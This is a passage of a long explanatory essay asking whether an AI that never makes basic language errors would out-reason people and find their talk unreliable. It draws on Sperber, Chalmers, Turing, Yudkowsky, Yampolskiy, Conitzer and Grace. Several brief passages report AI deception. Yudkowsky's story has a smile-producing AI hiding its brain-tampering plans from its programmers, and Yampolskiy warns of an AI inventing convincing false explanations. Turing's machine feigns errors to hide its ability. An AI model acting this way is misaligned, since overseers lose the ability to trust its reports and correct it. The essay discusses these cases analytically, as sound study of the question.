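# Would an AI that never makes basic language errors find what people say unreliable?

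## The question and the argument behind it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from enormous collections of human writing. Suppose one of them stopped making basic language errors, such as misreading a "not" or missing what a speaker meant. Some people expect that it would also reason far better than humans do, notice how much of what they say is wrong, and come to treat human talk as unreliable. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have given reasons for and against parts of this argument, mostly while working on other questions.

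*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which Barbara has asked Joan to bring a bottle of champagne to a dinner party. Andy, who had taken Joan for an underpaid junior academic, objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara answers, "Joan has money." Andy can go wrong in two ways. He might take Barbara to mean that Joan has some money rather than none, which is true of almost everybody and doesn't answer his objection. In that case he has misunderstood her. Or he might see that she means Joan can easily afford champagne, but still believe that Joan can't. Then he has understood Barbara and judged her claim false. If Joan is in fact rich, he is still wrong, but knowing English better would not correct his mistake.

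Sperber and colleagues argue that speakers want listeners to understand them and then to think or act accordingly. A listener can do the first without the second. In their example, Andy works out what Barbara means by asking what she could be saying that would be worth his attention if he believed it. Whether he does believe it depends on whether he finds reasons for doubt. So an AI that never misunderstood anyone could still reject much of what it heard.

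The two failures are easy to confuse, because a misunderstanding often looks like a disagreement. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers takes a case from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them, and onlookers argue over whether the man has gone round the squirrel. They agree about how both have moved and differ only over what "go round" means. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word in it means. A rough test is to settle the word's meaning and see whether any dispute remains. Another philosopher, Knoll, gives the example of two people who merely seem to disagree because they use "billion" differently. Some speakers have used it to mean a thousand million, and others a million million. Chalmers also discusses Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby Dick*,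 who insists that the whale is a fish while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. Ishmael and a zoologist could agree on all the facts about whales and still disagree about whether to call them fish.

Only a poor listener will conclude that Ishmael is ignorant. Perfect language skill by itself should therefore make people look somewhat more reliable, because the AI would not attribute to them false claims they never made. An argument that the AI would find people unreliable needs a premise about something other than language skill.

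### Language, reasoning and reliability

Language competence is skill at producing and understanding language. It covers grammar, word meaning, and what a speaker means in context. A basic language error is a mistake in any of these that an ordinary fluent adult would not make, or would notice at once.

To test grammar, researchers gave language models sentences such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and then asked whether Mary had deceived Lucy. People excelled, according to UABDivulga (2025), the science magazine of the Autonomous University of Barcelona. The models as a group did worse, though some did much better than others, and they made kinds of error that never appeared in the human answers. Newer models have replaced those but still have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes one reason. When a sentence contains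 "not", a model lowers its support for the answer it would otherwise have given and raises its support for the alternatives. Sometimes the adjustment is too weak, and the model still gives the original answer.

Someone who hears that a neighbour ran into an old friend at the market and asks whether anybody got hurt has made an error of word meaning. Errors of context are harder to pin down. Dan Sperber's *Understanding verbal understanding* uses the sentence "It's late", which by itself seems to be about the hour. Said on a railway platform by someone looking at the departures board, it is probably about the train, and a listener who replies that it's only nine in the morning has made a basic error without misunderstanding any of the words.

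Programmers have struggled with this last layer for decades. In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, published in Quanta Magazine, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell recalls learning on an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which tried to guess what the user had intended by a faulty instruction. She also describes a man who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a program that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and it started driving backwards. Much popular worry about AI concerns a machine like this, extremely capable but too literal, whereas the AI in this question would know exactly what the man wanted.

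Researchers disagree about what counts as language. Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish formal competence, the knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to understand and use language in the world. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) places sound structure, word formation, syntax and word meaning on the formal side, and notes that functional competence may draw on non-linguistic thinking. The context layer belongs mostly with functional competence. Anyone who counts it as part of language is therefore already including some reasoning, and will find it easier to believe that language and reasoning go together than a critic who counts only grammar and word meaning. Some of the disagreement in this area is verbal in Chalmers's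 sense, because it comes from different uses of the word "language".

"Never" can be read as meaning that the AI can make its chance of error as small as it likes. The blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?* draws on a result about circuits. If each gate's error rate is below a fixed threshold, a moderate amount of extra work can make the whole circuit's error rate exponentially small. People correct themselves too inconsistently to benefit from this, but the post argues that an AI that designed itself could, and so could avoid errors whenever it wanted to, as reliably as it liked. The post adds that "error" is a fuzzy notion for the kind of thinking people do. That seems right, and it is a reason to consider only basic errors, on which fluent adults agree, and to leave out questions such as whether a speaker was being sarcastic, which may have no settled answer.

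Reasoning ability is skill at reaching true conclusions and making good plans from what one knows, in any subject. A capability gap is a large difference in reasoning ability between two parties, here an AI system and people. Neither definition ties reasoning to language. For example, a person can understand every sentence of a bad lease and still make the mistake of signing it.

Reliability is the share of a speaker's claims on a given subject that are true. For Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant is both competent and benevolent, and either quality can vary with the topic and the occasion. One might trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Sperber and colleagues also think dishonesty is the bigger danger among people, because other people are, on average, mistaken no more often than we are, since "we" and "they" are the same people. That symmetry would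 not hold for a listener that reasoned far better than any speaker, and such a listener could find honest people a poor source simply because they were wrong.

### Why language became the test

The idea that a mind can be judged by its language is older than any machine that could hold a conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took one of their parts. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it after five minutes of questions.

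Turing liked typed conversation because it hides the body but can test nearly everything else. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a chess endgame problem. Handling any such question would take broad knowledge and reasoning, so conversation could serve as a sample of the whole mind. In his example, the witness takes about thirty seconds to do the sum and answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721.

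Turing doesn't remark on the slip, but it fits a point he makes later. Some critics held that a machine's "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic would give it away, and he replied that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose. Success at the game is therefore evidence of something like human ability, but it can't show how far a machine exceeds that level, because a much better reasoner would have to hide its ability. Turing also distinguished errors of functioning, where a machine departs from its design, from errors of conclusion, where it works as designed but its output is false. He thought a machine that draws general conclusions from experience will sometimes draw wrong ones, however well it runs. Similarly, a system could read every sentence correctly and still reach false conclusions from what it read.

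Later researchers gave Turing's intuition a label, calling a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would amount to building a machine with general human intelligence. Understanding natural language was a standard example. A 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* gives the reasoning for translation. A translator has to read and write both languages, follow the author's argument, know what the text is about and carry over what the author intended, so a machine would need linguistic skill, reason, knowledge and social intelligence at once. The label imitates "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation for problems related in such a way that a fast method for one would yield a fast method for a whole class. Mathematicians can prove that connection, but "AI-complete" has no comparable proof and was always an informed guess about which abilities occur together.

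Chatbots have since made the guess harder to defend. Pothos and Widdows (2025) write in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that chatbots can "do" language apparently as well as people can, and they take that as a reason to ask whether chatbots are intelligent in the way people are. Turing hoped his game would make that question unnecessary.

### The argument in five steps

The pessimistic line of thought comes out as follows.

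1. A system that never makes basic language errors must understand what people are talking about.
2. Understanding of that kind comes with reasoning ability far above the human level.
3. A far better reasoner finds many ordinary claims false or badly supported.
4. It therefore treats human talk as unreliable.
5. It therefore gives people's words little weight, or the two sides cannot communicate well.

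The argument combines claims that several people made for different purposes, and no one writer holds all of it. Steps 1 and 2 together make up the bundling claim, that a system without basic language errors would also reason far better than people. One part of the argument comes from the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a 2014 online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book on machines that surpass human intelligence. This is the idea that a machine at least as good as people at every mental skill would in practice be much better at many of them.

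Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, has backed something close to steps 3 and 4. In June 2025, Business Today (2025) reported, he announced a plan to have a new version with "advanced reasoning" rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and deleting errors. He wanted to retrain the model on the result because existing data contained "far too much garbage", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*. According to the same article, an xAI employee had instructed Grok in February 2025 to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation, a change the company called unauthorised. An AI may therefore judge people to be wrong because of its own reasoning or because of its owner's staff, and the five steps concern only its reasoning.

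One objection to step 1 is that a system can master the form of language and miss its meaning. *Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the debate, finds versions of this view in several writers, including Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who separate linguistic form from the world outside language that gives it meaning. Turing anticipated the objection. Examiners use oral examinations to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion", and he imagined a machine being examined on Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well, the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. Asked about "a winter's day", which does scan, it answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that sustained answers of this quality would be hard to dismiss as a trick. The context layer also weakens the objection,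 because a system with no idea what trains are would soon misread "It's late".

A second objection to step 1 is that freedom from error is a strange test of understanding. *Studies of Human Error Rate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites research that finds high rates of human error on basic tasks, even with double-checking. If errors proved a lack of understanding, people would lack it too. This suggests that errors and understanding are only loosely connected, though it leaves open whether a system that made no errors would have to understand.

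The bundling claim is the part of the argument most open to objection, and the objection applies to step 2. Mahowald and colleagues hold that language and thought are separate abilities that rely on different brain mechanisms in people, so excelling at one doesn't guarantee ability in the other. Step 2 also wouldn't follow even if the "AI-complete" claim were a theorem, because the theorem would imply a machine about as capable as a person, and step 2 requires one far more capable.

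Philosophers of language object to step 3. Donald Davidson's principle of charity holds that to interpret a speaker at all, one must take most of the speaker's beliefs to be true. If that is right, a competent listener could not find most ordinary talk false. Others point to loose talk, which is strictly inaccurate but accurate enough for its purpose, such as saying "it's three o'clock" at 2:58. A listener who counts that as an error has misunderstood what the speaker was claiming, and the argument assumes the machine doesn't make that kind of mistake.

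Step 4 moves, without support, from doubting claims to doubting speakers. A physicist may think a neighbour is hopeless on quantum mechanics, but that is no reason to doubt the neighbour about when the bins go out. People are reliable on some subjects and not on others, so "human talk is unreliable" means little unless the subject is specified. People do often make this move because, as Sperber and colleagues note, adjusting trust to each topic takes more effort than relying on a general impression. Whether a machine would need this shortcut is a separate question.

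The two endings of step 5 match Andy's two ways of failing. A machine that gave people's words little weight would understand them without accepting them. It would show people little deference, meaning it would seldom let their judgement settle what it believes or does. But speakers don't always ask for deference. Someone who sets out an argument wants the listener to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premises, whoever is speaking, and a listener who doesn't trust the speaker can still check whether it does.

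The other ending, poor communication, is hard to reconcile with step 1, which grants that the machine understands people. The failure would have to come largely from people not understanding the machine. This is a reasonable worry, since *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that many leading models write sentences that are grammatical but outside normal human usage, and that such sentences are associated with difficulty in comprehension. It suggests that this happens because the training that makes models good at coding and mathematics does not necessarily reward them for being easy to follow. But people constantly notice and fix misunderstandings in conversation, a process called repair, and a patient can ask a doctor for a plainer explanation without having the doctor's knowledge.

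In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix explains why a failure here would be serious. LaCroix argues that getting an AI to act on human values is fundamentally a problem of unequal information, like that between a car owner and a mechanic who says several parts need replacing. The owner can't check, and the mechanic may profit from that. Language is the richest means people have of sharing information in such situations, and LaCroix concludes that without it, values can't be robustly aligned.

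## The view that mastering language means out-reasoning people

Few people have argued outright that mastering language means out-reasoning people. A commenter in a 2010 online discussion said something close to it, writing that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of very capable AI, replied "Well said." The commenter reasoned that computers had taken only a few decades to get from making legal chess moves to beating grandmasters, and that the step from understanding English to running the planet might be just as quick. Another participant objected that decades earlier people would have said the same about playing good chess, and would have been wrong.

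Anyone who believes that mastering language means out-reasoning people has to explain why language is different from chess. One answer in the same discussion was that understanding language takes a much deeper model of the world than playing a game does.

### Any fact might matter

In the sentence "The landlord evicted the tenant because he hadn't paid since March," "he" is the tenant. If the sentence ends with "because he wanted the flat for his daughter" instead, "he" is the landlord. Grammar allows either reading in both cases. Readers pick the right one because they know that tenants owe rent and that owners sometimes want a property back for their family. AI researchers call pairs like this Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd.

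Understanding what someone implies also takes knowledge of facts. Suppose someone asks whether to take the boat out, and a friend answers, "The barometer's dropped ten since breakfast." The friend means no, but a listener who doesn't know that falling pressure brings bad weather won't understand that. Or suppose someone offers guests mushrooms that Dad picked, and one of them asks, "Isn't he colour-blind?" The guest is giving a warning, which only people who know that colour helps to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones will understand.

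It's hard to see where the list of useful facts would end, because anyone can build a sentence around almost any fact. For example, in "Ola left the tin soldier beside the lead one in an oven at 250 degrees until it melted," "it" is the tin soldier, because tin melts at about 232 degrees Celsius and lead at about 327. The need for such broad knowledge is a common reason for calling language "AI-complete", according to *AI-Complete* by Alex_Altair and Costanza R.

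The tin soldier example also shows a weakness in the argument. Most fluent adults don't know the melting point of tin and would have to guess, so a machine that misread the sentence would not be making a basic language error as defined here. Avoiding basic errors takes only the knowledge that ordinary adults have.

A defender can reply that ordinary adults know different things. A nurse can easily read a handover note that would baffle a sailor, who would have no trouble with a barometer. A machine that talks to everybody without making a mistake its listener's colleagues would notice needs the everyday knowledge of every trade, which no person has. Tom Cunningham of the Integrity Institute argues in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) that language models do acquire something like it. He points out that people mostly write about what they know, so a model that learns the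 typical answer to each question will talk about water like a hydrologist, about insects like an entomologist and about astrology like an astrologer.

I think this reply shows that such a machine would know more than any one person, but it gives less support to the idea that the machine would reason better. Working out who "he" is takes only a very small inference, because speakers choose words they expect their listeners to understand immediately. Many claims that are easy to understand are extremely hard to check.

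Cunningham also argues that understanding language has a ceiling. A sentence has a given meaning roughly because people take it to have that meaning, so human interpretation is the standard of correctness. A machine can interpret sentences more consistently than people do, or beat amateurs where experts set the answers, but it can't discover that everybody has misunderstood "the landlord evicted the tenant". Reasoning has no such ceiling, since everybody can be wrong about a question in physics. A machine that never misreads anyone could therefore still be better or worse than people at reasoning.

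It is also hard to tell when a machine has mastered language. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* recalls a 2010 promotion in which IBM claimed that its Watson system understood natural language "with all its ambiguity and complexity". Watson became a champion at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but later failed badly at IBM's aim of transforming medicine. Defenders of the knowledge argument can fairly answer that Watson never had the mastery they are talking about. But then an impressive performance is poor evidence of mastery, and they need some other way to recognise it.

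### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The next argument starts from how language models learn. A model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −log *p*. Measured in bits, the penalty is 1 for a probability of one half and about 10 for a probability of one in a thousand. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

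Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues against the common conclusion that such a model can't become smarter than the people whose writing it learns from. (GPT is the family of models behind ChatGPT.) The paper's clearest example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of meaningless characters. Cryptographers design these functions so that a computer can run them forwards in an instant, but working back from the string to the text is practically impossible. Suppose somebody writes a sentence, computes its hash, and posts the hash followed by the sentence. This is easy for the writer, but a reader who wants to predict the sentence from the hash has to reverse the function.

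The same thing happens whenever a text gives a result before its cause. A web page might list a large number followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the number is very hard. Scientific papers report results that no reader could have worked out beforehand, and news stories report events that nobody saw coming. A perfect predictor of all this text would have to be far more capable than the people who wrote it.

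Yudkowsky applies the point to mistakes as well. People make errors when they write, and a model learns to predict those errors. He compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them. She may reproduce all of that person's mistakes accurately without being prone to any of them herself.

A commenter under the post used the hash example to show how predicting differs from imitating. A model that only had to produce a convincing page could choose a sentence, compute its hash, and print the hash followed by the sentence. But its sentence would almost never be the one on the real page, so training doesn't reward this method. The model does better by giving each possible character of the hash equal probability. If asked to write such a page, it would print a random string and then an unrelated sentence.

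Another commenter accepted that human ability sets no limit here, but thought Yudkowsky had concluded too much from this. The commenter argued that real systems have limited computing power and have to use it where it helps most, so we can infer little about a system from a perfect score it will never come near. People would love to predict lottery numbers, for example, but we can't judge how clever they are from that.

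The incentive is weak, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that sentences following their own hashes make up one token in a million, and that the model's penalty is normally 3 bits per token. Breaking every hash would then lower its average penalty by at most three millionths of a bit. Slightly better guesses about ordinary prose would lower it far more and be much easier to learn.

The same commenter explained errors differently. Some human errors are random, and no sensible system would try to predict them. Others are systematic, and often the simplest way to predict one is to copy the process that produced it. A model that did this would be more like someone who shares the mistake than like Yudkowsky's actress. It might reproduce a common fallacy perfectly without representing it as a fallacy.

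A third comment gives an example of why a hard task need not produce a strong player. In its version of rock-paper-scissors, each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem, but a program can win a third of its games without learning anything about codes.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to rebut the claim that imitation limits a model to the level of its sources. His critic agreed with him on that narrower point.

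Whether a real model outperforms its sources depends partly on how it makes its predictions. To predict the end of a news story, it could model the events directly, or it could model a person thinking through what will happen next. One commenter observed that if most of its useful thinking is of the second kind, it is reusing steps that people already know how to take. For example, a model that learns chess only from human games will learn to play like a human, and specialist programs would beat it easily. But another commenter pointed out that if each game record names the winner before listing the moves, starting a new record with "White wins" might produce better play than any in the collection.

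Cunningham describes more ordinary ways of beating the people one imitates, such as averaging their answers. Suppose three people estimate the height of a 100-metre hill as 95, 100 and 111 metres. They miss by about 5.3 metres on average, but the mean of their answers is 102, which misses by only 2. The error of the average can never be larger than the average of the errors. It can easily be larger than the best person's error, though, as it is here, where one person was exactly right. Averaging also doesn't correct an error that everyone makes in the same direction.

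Cunningham imagines a model that learned from many astronomical records and picked up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. If someone asked it in conversation where Venus will be on 16 June, it might give the answer an astronomer would give, which would be wrong. If someone gave it the start of an observation log for 16 June to complete, it might give the true position. A machine can therefore have better information than people and still repeat what people say, depending on what it is asked to predict.

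### How people did at the models' own task

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had people play the prediction game. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports that sixty players read the start of a web document and guessed the next token, seeing the right answer after each guess. They got 29 percent of their 18,530 guesses right, while GPT-3, a large model for its time, got 49 percent on the same material. Even a model with 125 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), tiny by later standards, scored higher than every player but one, who had made only 70 guesses.

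Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each and scored between 26 and 32 percent. Some of the players were Redwood staff and advisers, who the researchers thought were trying hard.

Models have to give probabilities rather than single guesses, so the researchers also showed people pairs of tokens and asked how likely each was to be the real one. Across 1,640 comparisons, people did worse than a model with only two layers. This result is less reliable, because people are bad at stating probabilities, some players found the scoring confusing, and the interface allowed only eleven possible answers.

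I think these results count against the bundling claim, even though the machines were already superhuman at the task they had learned. The small models that beat people at guessing tokens wrote less coherent text than people did. The researchers explain that much of the game consists of guessing sentence structure and word choice, and that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue a coherent paragraph, whereas a predictor has to weigh all of them.

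The players are also a counterexample. They are fluent adults who make hardly any basic language errors, yet they guessed wrong seven times in ten, and they reason at the human level. So a speaker can avoid basic errors without being a superhuman predictor or reasoner. If the bundling claim is true, it must be because of how machines develop and the order in which their abilities arise.

### If language comes last

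The *Superintelligence Reading Group* discussed the idea that a machine as good as people at everything would be much better than them at most things. The idea comes from AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, which points out on its page about "human-level" AI that mental skills are diverse. If a machine counts as human-level only once it matches people at every skill, its other skills will have passed human level by the time its slowest one reaches it.

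A small calculation gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose there are ten skills, and the machine's levels in them follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with average *m* and standard deviation *s*. Suppose also that the skills rise together, so that *m* goes up while the gaps between skills stay the same. In ten draws from a normal distribution, the lowest falls on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the highest about 1.54 above it. When the weakest skill reaches the human level *h*, then

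*m* − 1.54*s* = *h*, so *m* = *h* + 1.54*s*,

and the best skill stands at about *h* + 3.08*s*. The machine is about 1.5 standard deviations above people on average, and about 3 above them at its best. With a hundred skills the figures would be about 2.5 and 5.

These are standard deviations of the machine's own skills, and nobody knows how large they are on a human scale. If one equaled the standard deviation among people, the machine's average skill would beat about 94 percent of people, and its best skill would be at a level that about one person in a thousand reaches. If the machine's skills were nearly equal to one another, it would barely exceed people at anything. The number of skills also depends on how one counts them, since "reasoning" could be one skill or fifty.

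The bundling claim follows from this only if language is the last skill to arrive. In that case, when the last basic language errors disappeared, reasoning, as one of the nine other skills, would be on average about 1.7 standard deviations above the human level. If language came third from last, the figure would be about 0.7. If language came first, reasoning would be about 1.7 standard deviations below the human level. Someone with no idea where language comes in the order should expect reasoning to be at the human level, on average.

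The first AI that never makes basic language errors might well reason far better than people, if reasoning keeps improving while the last few errors remain. Models can hold a fluent conversation and still misread a "not". But the AI's lead would be due to timing. Developers who cared enough about negation could fix those errors early, and the AI would not reason any better as a result.

The evidence so far suggests that AI acquired most language ability early. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so soon, for instance before it could match people in general science. He says this led them to update some of their models of AI. His admission is useful because the order surprised even people who had an unusually strong sense that very capable AI was coming.

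Bensinger was responding to an argument about what to conclude from the surprise. Matthew Barnett's post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether MIRI's researchers should now think it easier to give AI the right values, given how well GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and respect moral limits. Bensinger replies that good language skill would make the problem look easy only to someone who had thought poor language skill made it hard, and he says MIRI's researchers never thought that. Barnett insists that he wasn't accusing them of expecting AI to misunderstand human values.

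In support, Bensinger quotes a story that Yudkowsky told in a 2016 talk. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and at first it does so by making people happy. As it gets smarter, it asks in plain English whether it may inject people with heroin. The programmers forbid that, and it looks for other ways to tamper with brains, hiding its plans because it understands that they would object. The story doesn't depend on the machine misunderstanding anybody. Bensinger also cites an earlier MIRI paper's comparison with evolution, which "intended" sex for reproduction. People understand this and use contraception anyway.

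MIRI's researchers did hold a related belief that is easy to mistake for the bundling claim. Yudkowsky says he would always have expected a superintelligence to be very good at predicting human text. The bundling claim is the converse, that an AI that has mastered language must also be highly capable, and it doesn't follow from Yudkowsky's expectation.

People still argue about what Yudkowsky's "Well said" committed him to in 2010. One later reader took it as a forecast that superintelligence would arrive soon after machines understood English, and noted that it could still come true on a scale of decades. If it does, machines will have mastered English before they could out-reason people, and something other than that mastery will have given them the ability.

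## The view that a large gap would make communication hard

Some writers doubt that people could still communicate with an AI that reasoned far better than they do, even if its English were perfect. They have two difficulties in mind. People might not understand what the AI told them, as when a patient can't follow a surgeon's explanation. Or the AI might understand people's instructions but get no guidance from them, because it had options for which people have no concepts. A surgeon has this second difficulty if a patient has asked only for "whatever is natural" and the choice is between two kinds of artificial valve.

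### Explanations that people could not follow

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that, for some of its decisions, an advanced AI could not give an explanation that was both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also argues that, for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

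His example for the first claim is a lender's AI that weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. It could report all hundred with their weights, which would be no use to the applicant. Or it could name only the one or two facts that counted most, which would be inaccurate because those facts alone might have led to a different decision.

Yampolskiy generalizes the point by comparing explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing information. There are 2<sup>N</sup> strings of N binary digits but only 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten them all, and none can shorten more than about one in 500 of them by ten or more digits. The theorem is correct, but it is about arbitrary strings, and a decision made for good reasons usually has some pattern that can be compressed. A good explanation can also leave out nearly everything in an applicant's file, as when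 a loan officer says "the repayments would take 70 percent of your income."

Complete accuracy is also a standard that nobody meets. Yampolskiy points out that people can't explain how they recognise a face, and he concludes that this limit applies to every sufficiently complex intelligence. If so, the limit doesn't come from a capability gap, and it doesn't stop two equally clever people from communicating.

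The second claim has more to do with the gap. Here Yampolskiy treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. This standard is more sensible because the program doesn't have to describe its own workings and a much weaker player can check the moves. But some proofs are too long or complex for anyone to follow.

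People have some practice with long proofs, though. In 1976 two mathematicians proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, which nobody could realistically have done by hand. Mathematicians could understand why checking those cases would settle the question without checking them all themselves, and most came to accept the theorem.

Yampolskiy also predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that would take an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high, and he thinks the real limit may be much lower. The figure means very little, because modern IQ tests rank people against one another, with the average set at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. A score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above average, which about one person in 10<sup>23</sup> would reach on a normal distribution. The best performer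 among the eight billion people alive would score about 195. Nobody scores 250 because there aren't enough people, and that would still be true if everyone were much cleverer.

An older method of calculating IQ divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. On that scale, a four-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old would score 250, and typical ten-year-olds could understand whatever that child could. Some concepts may well be beyond all of us, but we can't use IQ scores to identify them.

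Yampolskiy has better evidence from university admissions, although it bears on a slightly different question. Students heading for the mathematical sciences average 163 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American test for graduate applicants, and those heading for history average 148. The scores help to predict who will keep up with a course, but they don't measure what the history students could understand if they had ten years.

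Yampolskiy's most familiar comparison is with explaining things to children. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from may hear that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join in the mother's tummy, while a younger child may hear about a stork. Yampolskiy presents these as the kinds of answer people give when a child can't understand the full explanation. But the seed-and-egg answer is true, and the child can ask sensible questions about it. An AI could give adults simplified explanations of that kind. It could also, as he warns, make up a convincing story to suit the listener, and someone who can't follow the full explanation will have trouble telling a simplification from a lie.

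### Choices that human concepts do not cover

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the AI researcher Vincent Conitzer worries that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people across the board, would have options that we could never have thought of and that our concepts would fit badly. He sets aside whether an AI would want to follow instructions and, for the most part, whether it would take them too literally. No human can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he uses an analogy with humans and ants. He writes seven short memoirs of imagined people who somehow serve the interests of ants, as the ants themselves conceive of those interests.

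In the fifth memoir, a fungus is killing the ants. The humans have had time to study disease and know what is happening, but they are only allowed to do things that an ant would recognise. When they find an infected ant, they steer it away from the colony and keep the others from going near it. They are not allowed to develop an antifungal drug, because that is too far from anything an ant could understand. Eventually the fungus spreads despite their efforts, and many colonies collapse.

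The restriction looks foolish, but Conitzer has described what can happen without it. The humans in the second memoir get great satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them next to ant colonies, and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first. The ants could never have thought to forbid this, and nobody could explain anteater farms to them afterwards.

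Nobody in either story misunderstands what the ants want done. An AI with flawless language skills could run into the same problem without thinking that people were wrong about anything.

People could get around this by giving instructions about results and leaving the methods to the AI. "Keep the colony alive" covers antifungal drugs even if the ants don't know such drugs exist, and people already instruct doctors and plumbers this way. This works less well when new options make the result itself unclear. Doctors used to treat people as dead once their heartbeat and breathing had stopped. Then ventilators made it possible to keep a heart beating in a body whose brain had permanently stopped working, and doctors could no longer be sure what "keep her alive" meant. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed a new criterion for death based on the brain, and many countries later changed their laws.

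Some concepts may turn out to refer to nothing real. Conitzer mentions people who care about what happens to ghosts. An AI that knows there are no ghosts would understand a request to leave them in peace, but it's hard to say what would count as carrying it out.

The ants in the last memoir can't revise their concepts as people did with death, so the humans try to do it for them. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop. The Council's own members disagree about this. Conitzer isn't sure there is an answer, since ants that could understand such a choice would be a different sort of creature.

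His argument is therefore strongest if people would be as helpless with an AI's options as ants are with spaceships. If the AI could explain those options, people could argue for a while and then change the concept, as they did after ventilators arrived.

### What ants lack

When someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with people instead of killing them, a common reply is that we don't trade with ants. In the post *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) of AI Impacts disputes the usual explanation, that ants have nothing we want or nothing we couldn't simply take.

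Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops, or look for smoke inside a wall. Grace estimates that a million ants, each eating about 2 milligrams a day, would need 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She allows $5 in case they want more than subsistence. A colony of meat ants can strip a small carcass of about 1.5 kilograms in perhaps three weeks, or some 70 grams a day, and the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than that. So the ants could keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

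Grace argues that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. If we could tell them just that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so Grace concludes that the comparison with ants fails in the most important respect.

She considers the reply that an AI's concepts might be so far beyond ours that it would think talking to us was hopeless. She answers that a useful bargain needs very few shared concepts. Being able to tell ants "Go over there and we won't kill you" would greatly improve our relations with them. Researchers have tested how much two parties of unequal ability can communicate to each other, but a bargain like that would need very little communication.

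Grace's and Conitzer's views are compatible, I think, because they concern different amounts of communication. A few shared words are enough for a deal about who stays out of the kitchen. Telling an AI how to look after humanity for the next thousand years takes many more, and some of them may not exist yet. Grace also grants that language may not be the only obstacle to dealing with ants, which may have too few concepts or too little memory to keep a promise for even five minutes. People have neither problem to nearly the same degree. She acknowledges that her argument doesn't address the worry that an AI may eventually be able to do everything people can, and would then have no reason to hire us even though it could talk to us easily.

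### Whether people can understand anything

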